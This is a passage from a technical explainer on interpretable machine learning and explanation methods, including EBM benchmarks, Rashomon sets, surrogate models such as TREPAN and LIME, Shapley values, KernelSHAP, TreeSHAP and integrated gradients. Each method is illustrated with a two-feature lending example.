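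Researchers in vision and language reply that Rudin's argument assumes someone has already found good features. A feature such as "number of prior offences" summarizes a great deal of human work, but pixels and words don't come with such summaries, so a network has to learn its own. Rudin largely accepts this and limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) agree that deep learning leads in computer vision but deny that it has an edge on most other problems. Rudin cites prototype networks as evidence that even image models can be readable, since they were about as accurate as the networks she started from. But they keep most of the original network, so they show that making the last stage readable loses little accuracy, not that the whole model could be made readable with as little loss. No rule list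 or additive score comes close to what a current language model can do, and efforts to make language models readable, such as training transformers with most of their weights set to zero, are still recent.

The question is easier to test on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an old finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Newer studies mostly compare EBMs with boosted trees such as LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up the predictions of many trees that combine many features.

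*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared the EBM with LightGBM and XGBoost on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM averaged 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost 0.9168, but 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM did especially well on those. Judging by the averages, LightGBM was ahead of the EBM by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets, so the difference between them is tiny either way.

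A study of heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), also found almost no gap. "Leakage" here means features that give away the answer. An EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the boosted-tree model CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, and TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

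A broader benchmark is less favourable. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 they judged to be realistic prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) print a 99-entry leaderboard for those datasets to show where their own model ranks. The table below gives the best entry for each type of model. The win rates are calculated from the Elo gaps, and the last column is the leaderboard's estimate of how much room each entry leaves for improvement.

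| Best entry of its type | Elo | Expected win rate against the best EBM | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The EBM beats the random forest, which is a black box, and isn't far behind the boosted trees. The large gap is between all of these and the pretrained networks, most of which didn't exist when Rudin wrote. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model can lose nearly every comparison by a margin too small to matter to a bank. The last column suggests that the margins here are often larger than that. The best EBM entry combines several fitted EBMs, so a person would have more curves to read than with a single EBM.

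Choosing the wrong readable model can reduce accuracy more than limiting the choice to readable models does. Billa and colleagues compared only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search through possible formulas) did best, and linear models were near the bottom. For yes/no outcomes, most methods' results overlapped, and no property of the dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. So a developer who tries a linear regression, finds it inaccurate and switches to a black box still doesn't know how much accuracy she would have lost with the best readable model.

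### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that readable models will often be accurate. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose error is close to that of the best one:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

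Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models being considered, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the developer will tolerate.

She argues that because data are finite, they may not single out one model, and many different models may fit about equally well. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes some functions that a simpler function could approximate closely, and then the simpler function belongs in the set too. As evidence that these sets are often large, she points out that random forests, neural networks and other methods tend to perform alike on the same data despite their different forms.

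Rudin offers the argument as a reason to look for a readable model, not as proof that one exists. A set could contain millions of models, none of them readable. The argument is weakest where one method clearly beats the others, as with images and perhaps now with some tables.

Finding a readable member is a separate problem. A dataset with 30 features has more than a billion subsets of features, and choosing the best one for a linear model is hard in the worst case. Vidal and Ferry are fairly optimistic because, they report, general-purpose solvers for such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

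When a Rashomon set is large, the developer also has to choose among models that are about equally accurate. Critics of decision trees complain that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can pick whichever accurate tree makes the most sense, though she notes that not all researchers agree. The people the model judges may object to this freedom, because two models that are each right about 80 of 100 borrowers can disagree about as many as 40 of them.

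In the heart-disease study, for example, TabICL and the EBM differed by only 0.001 in score, but the pretrained networks' predictions correlated with the EBM's at just 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the boosted trees. A hospital that used TabICL could switch to the EBM with almost no loss in overall performance. But it couldn't read the EBM to find out why TabICL had flagged a particular patient, because the EBM might not have flagged her.

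## How surrogate models are built

The EBM in the heart-disease study could not explain TabICL's predictions because it was trained on patients' outcomes. To turn it into a surrogate, an analyst would have to train it on TabICL's predictions instead. The analyst would also have to choose which patients, real or synthetic, to run through TabICL and how simple to make the surrogate. These choices can change the explanation even though TabICL stays the same.

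### Copying the whole model

A global surrogate is a copy of the target over its whole range of inputs. An analyst builds one in four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the target on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a small tree, to the recorded outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Because the target supplies the labels, the analyst can make up as many inputs as she has time to run.

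If the outputs are labels, the simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the surrogate $g$ and the target $f$ give the same label. When one label is rare, even a useless surrogate can have a high agreement rate. If the target flags 12 patients in 100, a surrogate that flags nobody still agrees with it 88% of the time. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which is 0 for a surrogate that flags nobody and high only for one that flags most of the patients the target flags and few others.

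If the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}}{\text{SST}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the target's average output. SSE adds up the squared gaps between surrogate and target, and SST adds up the squared gaps between the target's outputs and their average. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1. A surrogate that always answers with the average has an $R^2$ of 0, and a worse one has a negative $R^2$.

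The approach goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented the TREPAN algorithm. Many earlier methods for turning a neural network into rules worked only with certain architectures or training procedures. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it would work equally well on other opaque models.

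Each question in a tree divides the data, so an ordinary tree-building algorithm may have only a handful of cases left when it chooses the later questions. TREPAN also generates artificial cases and gets the network's label for each. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, to choose each question. If the path to some point in the tree requires an age over 60 and high cholesterol, TREPAN generates patients who meet both conditions. It draws their other values at random and separately, using each feature's distribution in the training data, so some of these patients will have combinations of values that no real patient has.

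The algorithm extends the tree where this could improve fidelity the most. For each point $n$ at which the tree could grow, it calculates

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of cases that get to that point. If 40% of cases reach one point and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the product is 0.04. If 10% reach another and the agreement there is 50%, the product is 0.05, so TREPAN extends the tree at the second point, although far fewer cases reach it. Its questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which lets one question do the work of several.

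Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on four problems. Two of these were recognizing promoters, the DNA sequences where the copying of a gene begins, and finding the regions of DNA that code for proteins. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the recorded outcomes.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
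|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that copied a network predicted the real outcomes better than the trees that learned from those outcomes, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. On the protein problem, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. But TREPAN's questions are longer, and counting the conditions inside them narrows the gap to 36 against 155. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test whether people understood the trees. On promoters, someone using the tree to predict the network's output would be wrong in one case out of seven.

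*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improved the way such an algorithm invents cases. Its method fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data, so that invented cases fall into the same clusters as real ones. It samples directly from the part of this mixture that meets the conditions on a path through the tree. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards the cases that don't meet the conditions. If one case in a thousand meets them, it draws about a thousand cases to keep one, so it produces few new cases for questions deeper in the tree.

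Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. This limits the effect of chance in the sampling but doesn't guarantee that the final tree resembles the target. The procedure adds one question at a time, like the older tree-building methods that Rudin criticizes. Vidal and Ferry class this as a heuristic, so a better tree of the same size may exist. In practice, chance still affected the result. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 20,000 samples per question, two trees had the same question in the same place only 67% of the time on average. For born-again trees, the figure was 25%.

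Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 further combinations of dataset and target they tried. But fidelity depended heavily on the target. For two models that predicted student grades, the mean squared gap between tree and target was 0.40 when the target was a random forest and 4.27 when it was a neural network. The network's mean squared error was 6.60, so the tree typically differed from the network by about two points, while the network typically missed the actual grade by about two and a half.

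Bastani and colleagues also tested their trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a random forest for diabetes risk, using either a tree with 31 nodes or a rule list. One question asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the rule list, where they had to keep track of the order of the rules. The researchers then checked the answers against the forest itself. Of those they could check, all four from the tree were true of the forest, as were three of the four from the rule list.

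Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with various unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably recently seen a doctor who may have told them how to avoid diabetes. The team confirmed that the pattern was also in the forest and in the data, so the discovery does not depend on the tree being a good copy of the forest.

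Bastani and colleagues claim more than this when they write that a good approximation "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model." But they measure only outputs, and the three lending programs described earlier compute identical outputs in different ways.

### A straight line for the lending rule

The two-feature lender is small enough to show by hand what a surrogate can get right and wrong. Suppose an analyst runs all four possible applicants through the lender's model and fits a linear surrogate, giving each applicant equal weight. The line with the smallest squared error is

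$$g = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{income} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{record}$$

| Adequate income | Clean record | Lender's output | Surrogate's score | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/16 |

The squared gaps add up to 1/4. The lender's average output is 1/4, so SST is 3 × 1/16 + 9/16 = 3/4, and

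$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/4}{3/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the analyst grants every loan with a score above 0.5, the surrogate line reproduces all four decisions, so its agreement rate is 100% even though its $R^2$ is 0.67.

The surrogate agrees perfectly with the lender's rule, but its slopes don't describe that rule accurately. The surrogate adds half a point to anyone's score for a clean record. The lender's rule adds a full point if the applicant has an adequate income and nothing if she doesn't, and the slope of 1/2 is the average of the two. An applicant with a low income who read the slopes might conclude that clearing her record would get her halfway to a loan, but the lender would still refuse her.

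### LIME

A small model often can't follow a complicated target everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed copying the target only in the vicinity of the case that someone wants explained. For a case $x$, their method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is a class of readable models and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the target near $x$:

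$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered version of $x$, and $D$ is the distance between the two. The weight $\pi_x(z)$, known as the kernel, is 1 for $x$ itself and shrinks as the distance grows, at a rate set by the kernel width $\sigma$. The surrogate takes as input $z'$, a simplified description of $z$ in ones and zeros. For a document, each digit shows whether one of the original words is still there, and for a photograph, whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out.

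To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Perturb: delete randomly chosen words, and repeat this to get thousands of altered documents.
2. Query: run the target on each of them.
3. Weight: give more weight to the altered documents that are closer to the original.
4. Fit: use the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to select $K$ words, then set their coefficients by weighted least squares.

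The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for an explanation with more than $K$ words, so $K$ is a strict limit. In 2016, a laptop using 5,000 altered cases took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

One of the first uses of LIME was on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore confirm the problem LIME had revealed without relying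 on the surrogate.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also tested LIME on target models whose reasons they knew. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify product reviews using at most ten words per prediction. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a simple target uses, but weaker evidence that it gets the size of their weights right or that it works on targets nobody can read.

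Ribeiro and colleagues name two ways in which LIME can fail. First, the simplified description may leave out what the prediction depends on. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of visible and greyed-out patches can express the reason. Second, the target may curve sharply even near $x$, so that no linear surrogate will match it. They recommend measuring fidelity on the altered cases and showing the result to the user.

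### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel is a reasonable heuristic choice. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used game theory to derive a different one.

The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each gets the amount by which the payoff rises when she joins, and her Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. To explain a prediction, an analyst treats the features as the players and the target's output as the payoff. With $M$ features in the set $F$, the value of feature $i$ is

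$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The set $S$ contains the features that have already joined, and $v(S)$ is the target's output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to fill in a value. She can take it from one fixed case, called a baseline, or fill it in from each of a group of cases, called a background, and average the target's outputs. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the target's expected output given the known features, which takes correlations into account. In practice they usually treat the features as independent, and sometimes simplify further by replacing each missing feature with its average value.

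The approved applicant has an adequate income and a clean record, and the baseline applicant has neither. Adding income first leaves the output at 0, and adding the record then raises it to 1. In the reverse order, adding the record leaves the output at 0 and adding income raises it to 1. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 1/2.

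Now let the background be all four possible applicants, equally weighted. With nothing known, the average output is 1/4. Knowing either feature raises it to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 1/4 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \phi_{\text{record}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

The two values add up to 3/4, the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

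The choice of comparison matters more to someone the lender refuses. Suppose an applicant has an adequate income but late payments. If she is compared with a baseline applicant who has an inadequate income and late payments, both her features get 0, because the lender would refuse both people. These values are correct but don't help her understand the refusal. If she is compared with the background of all four applicants, her income gets +1/8 and her payment record gets −3/8.

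Lundberg and Lee's main theorem supports the use of Shapley values. They consider every explanation that gives each feature a single number and adds the numbers up, which includes LIME's. They ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, together with the starting value, add up to the target's output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets 0.
- Consistency: if the target changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number doesn't fall.

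Only Shapley values have all three. LIME's kernel doesn't guarantee local accuracy. The equally weighted line above isn't locally accurate, because it gives the approved applicant 3/4 instead of 1. The theorem applies once the analyst has decided how to fill in missing features, so it gives no reason to prefer 1/2 to 3/8.

Shapley values are expensive to calculate directly. Ten features can join in 3,628,800 orders. The orders share only 1,024 different sets of features, but that number doubles with each extra feature. KernelSHAP avoids going through them all by means of a regression. As in LIME, the analyst switches features on and off, runs the target and fits a linear model to the results. The difference lies in the weight she gives to each combination $z'$ with $|z'|$ features switched on:

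$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

and in leaving out the penalty for complexity. With these weights, the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model are the Shapley values.

The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the target exactly in those two cases. In the lending example with the baseline of neither feature, this means the intercept must be 0 and the two slopes must add up to 1. The other two combinations have equal weight, and the lender's output for both is 0, so the regression minimizes $\phi_{\text{income}}^2 + \phi_{\text{record}}^2$ while keeping the sum at 1, which gives 1/2 each. With the background of all four applicants, the intercept is 1/4, the slopes must add up to 3/4, and the same reasoning gives 3/8 each.

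KernelSHAP's weights are highest for combinations with very few or very many features switched on, so they don't measure closeness to the original input. With ten features, a combination with one feature switched on has a weight of 0.1, as does one with nine, while a combination with five has a weight of 1/700. An altered case that keeps only one of its ten original values therefore counts as much as one that keeps nine, whereas in LIME it would count for much less. A KernelSHAP explanation is local in that it concerns one prediction, but it also depends on the target model's outputs for inputs very unlike the one it explains.

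*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with the older approach of averaging over a random sample of feature orders. Regression with a penalty gave much more accurate estimates for two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100.

### What the analyst's choices decide

The lending rule also shows the effect of LIME's kernel width. Suppose the analyst again uses all four applicants, but weights each by $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D^2$ is the number of features on which they differ from the person whose case she is explaining. For the approved applicant, both slopes are then

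$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

The last two columns of the table are for the refused applicant with an adequate income and late payments.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Approved: each slope | Approved: weighted $R^2$ | Refused: income slope | Refused: record slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

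With a narrow kernel, the refused applicant learns that her payment record decides the outcome, which is true for anyone with her income. A very wide kernel gives her the same two slopes as everyone else. Narrowing the kernel also improves fidelity for the approved applicant, but the surrogate then describes fewer people. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it is almost exact for her and for applicants who differ from her in one feature, but its score for someone with neither feature is close to −1.

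Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use "coverage" to mean the size of the region that a surrogate describes, and argue that it trades off against fidelity and complexity. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can match the target better, or a simpler surrogate can match it equally well. But a very small region makes the explanation nearly useless, since it applies to almost nobody besides the person it was made for.

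Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted linear surrogates to 2,000 random points within various distances of a single case. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the widest region but negative in smaller ones, where the surrogate agreed with the network more often. An analyst who used only the widest region would have told the user that raising this feature makes the label more likely, even though it makes the label less likely near the user's own case. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of distances and checking how the coefficients change. They also suggest repeating each fit on fresh random points to see how much of the explanation is due to chance.

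For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is the background. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have an adequate income, 90% have a clean record, and the two are independent. If the analyst uses these applicants as the background, the approved applicant's income gets 0.475 and her clean record only 0.075. The lender still requires both, but her record gets little credit because it hardly distinguishes her from other applicants. These values explain why the lender approved her when it refused others, but they don't show that the lender cares little about payment records.

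The limit on the surrogate's complexity can matter just as much. If the analyst allows only one feature in the linear surrogate of the lender, income and payment record fit equally well, each with an $R^2$ of 1/3. Her software will pick one, perhaps because it comes first in the file, and the explanation will omit the other, even though the applicant needed both to get the loan.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, puts these choices into one framework. It treats common explanation methods as local function approximations. Each consists of a class of simple models, a way of altering the input and a measure of error, and the explanation is the simple model with the smallest error. KernelSHAP fits this description with linear models, features switched on and off at the frequencies that its kernel prescribes, and squared error. A method that is best under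 one weighting will generally not be best under another, so none is best everywhere. The three lines for the approved applicant illustrate this:

| | Both features | One feature | Neither | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's output | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Equal weights | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| KernelSHAP, baseline of neither feature | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| LIME with an extremely narrow kernel | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

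The equally weighted line has the smallest total error but is not exact for any applicant. The KernelSHAP line is exact for applicants with both features or neither, and the narrow LIME line is exact for everyone except applicants with neither. An analyst can say which line is best only after deciding which applicants matter. Different methods can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction without any of them being wrong by its own criterion.

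The conflict arises because no linear surrogate can match the lender on all four inputs. If the analyst adds a term for having both features at once, or uses a tree with two splits instead, the surrogate matches the lender exactly and the weights no longer matter.

### Local surrogates that are not straight lines

Several researchers have recently tried to improve LIME with more flexible surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses a model made of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. Such a surrogate could be flat up to an income of 20,000 and rise after that. The paper's method, HF-LIME, also creates altered cases differently. LIME draws them from the whole range of inputs and gives distant ones little weight, so few cases affect the surrogate when the kernel is narrow. HF-LIME picks a random direction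 and then a random distance, so most of its cases are near the original.

Experiments compared HF-LIME with LIME on five datasets, three kinds of target model and six kernel widths. On average, the typical gap between surrogate and target was 64.8% smaller with HF-LIME. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but a linear surrogate, had a gap 47% smaller than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing better inputs rather than from using a nonlinear surrogate. The test cases also came from this kind of sampling, which may have put LIME at a disadvantage.

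The experiments also raise doubts about LIME's default settings. By default, the kernel width grows with the number of features, which Shrestha and colleagues argue makes it too wide to be local. On a breast-cancer dataset with a neural network as the target, LIME's typical gap at the default width was 0.985. A surrogate that always output 0.5 could not have a gap above 0.5, because the target's outputs are probabilities. On the same task, LEMON's linear surrogate had a gap of 0.228, smaller than HF-LIME's 0.287.

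Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start from an ordinary decision tree and soften its splits. The softened tree sends a case partly down both branches, more evenly the closer the case is to the threshold, instead of entirely left or right. They can then adjust all the splits together to fit the target model better. The targets were neural networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets. The average local $R^2$ across the datasets was 0.51 for a linear surrogate and 0.75 for the softened tree. The largest gain was on California house prices, from 0.30 to 0.96. Even the softened tree reached only 0.58 on handwritten digits.

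The flexible surrogates were less stable on some datasets. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeatedly explained the same prediction with new random cases, the average similarity between explanations of the digits was 0.98 for the linear surrogates and 0.82 for the softened trees, where 1 means that the features keep the same relative weights. They suggest that this variation could help an analyst find a more insightful explanation, but that doesn't help a user who gets only one. They also say that the softened trees are still interpretable, but their experiments measured the fidelity and consistency of the explanations, not whether people could follow a tree in which a case goes down both branches at once.

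More flexible surrogates weren't always more faithful either. On house prices in Ames, the linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.87, the softened tree 0.71 and an ordinary tree 0.51. An analyst who chose the softened tree because it did best on the other seven datasets would have had a surrogate that was harder to read and less faithful to the target's outputs than the linear one.

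## Methods that use the model's own structure

The surrogates in the previous section need only the target model's inputs and outputs. An analyst who can also inspect the model's internals can follow a case through the branches of a decision tree, or calculate exactly how a network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. She may then be able to explain a prediction without fitting a second model, an approach that works best for trees.

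### TreeSHAP

When there are many features, KernelSHAP has to sample from their possible combinations, so its estimates vary from run to run. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that sampling is unnecessary if the model being explained is a tree or a sum of trees.

TreeSHAP has to calculate what a tree would output on average if only some features of a case were known. It starts at the root. If a node tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the case takes. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The result is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches.

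Repeating this for every set of known features would take time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in any tree and $M$ the number of features. TreeSHAP instead sends all the sets down the tree together. At each question it records what proportion of the sets goes each way, with a separate tally for each size of set, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. This takes time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

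The values are also the same every time. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that model-agnostic methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce nearly stable values for their experiments on a kidney-disease model with 333 features. Including values for pairs of features would have raised that to more than three years.

A method can use a tree's structure and still produce poor attributions. An older method, which Saabas devised but never formally published, follows a case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output when the tree splits on it. The 2018 paper tests it on a tree that assigns a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with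 both symptoms the average rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40, although the risk depends on both symptoms in the same way.

A modified tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. The average prediction now rises from 25 to 50 after the cough split and to 90 after the fever split. Cough's attribution is therefore 25, down from 40 in the original tree, even though cough now has more influence on the prediction. TreeSHAP averages over both orders of the symptoms. It gives each symptom 30 in the original tree, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the modified one.

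### The path-dependent and interventional versions

The algorithm above is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. The interventional version fills in missing features from a background of real cases, as KernelSHAP usually does. For each background case and each leaf, it finds which features must come from the case being explained, and which from the background case, for a mixture of the two to reach that leaf. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) points out that this makes each leaf an AND condition, whose Shapley values have a short formula. In the lender's tree, if the background case is an applicant with neither feature, the "grant" leaf requires both features to come from the approved applicant, so each feature gets 1/2, the same as with KernelSHAP.

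The interventional version measures how the model's output changes when an applicant's values replace other people's, even if the resulting combinations are unrealistic. Lundberg and colleagues meant the path-dependent version to estimate the model's average prediction for people who share some of the applicant's values. Chen and colleagues compared these two kinds of attribution. The two quantities are equal if the features are independent, but if the features are correlated, the path-dependent version may not match either.

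The lending rule shows why. Suppose that 40% of applicants have an adequate income and a clean record, 40% have neither, and 10% have each of the mixed combinations. A learning algorithm could produce a tree that asks about income first or one that asks about the record first, and these data give it no reason to prefer either. Both trees make the same decisions. For an approved applicant, the Shapley values are:

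| Calculation | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about the record first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the income-first tree, if only the applicant's income is known, the calculation reaches the question about records. Of the training cases that reached it, 80% had clean records, so the expected output is 0.8. If only her record is known, half the weight goes to refusal at the income question and the other half reaches the record question, whose answer is known, so the expected output is 0.5. The calculation uses the correlation between the features only in the first case.

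The feature with the larger value isn't always the one the tree checks first, either. If 10% of applicants have both features, 10% have neither and 40% have each feature alone, the income-first tree gives income 0.3 and the record 0.6.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built a similar example with continuous features. Their two trees compute the same function and are almost equally likely to result from training, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree for at least 27% of cases. The team works at Discover Financial Services, an American lender, and notes that the law requires such companies to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the factors an applicant is given could depend on which of two equivalent trees training happened to produce.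 More data would not necessarily help. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that even with unlimited data, the path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) write in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the path-dependent version is nevertheless more widely used because it is so efficient. They developed a faster way to compute it, which is now part of the XGBoost library. On 12 benchmark models, their method took from about a tenth to nearly all of the time TreeSHAP needed on an ordinary processor. The interventional version takes longer as the background grows, and the SHAP package's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 background cases.

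Since version 0.47, the package has defaulted to the interventional version if the analyst supplies a background and to the path-dependent one if she doesn't. She can therefore switch from one quantity to the other by leaving out an optional argument. Checking the total won't reveal the switch, because in both versions the values add up to the difference between the prediction and an average.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

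TreeSHAP's shortcut depends on the form of trees. For neural networks, researchers mostly use derivatives, which software already calculates during training.

A gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input. Consider a very small network with one unit:

$$f = \max(0,\; 2 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{record} - 3)$$

It outputs 1 for an applicant with both features and 0 for the other three, just as the lender's model does. For the approved applicant, both slopes are 2. For an applicant with an adequate income and late payments, the expression inside the brackets is −1, so the output is 0 and stays there after any small change, which makes both her slopes 0. Those slopes are correct, but they could lead her to think that her record doesn't matter, when clearing it would get her the loan.

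Integrated gradients avoid relying on the slope at one point. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions have a property called completeness:

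$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This holds because, at each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. Adding up those changes along the line gives the total change in output.

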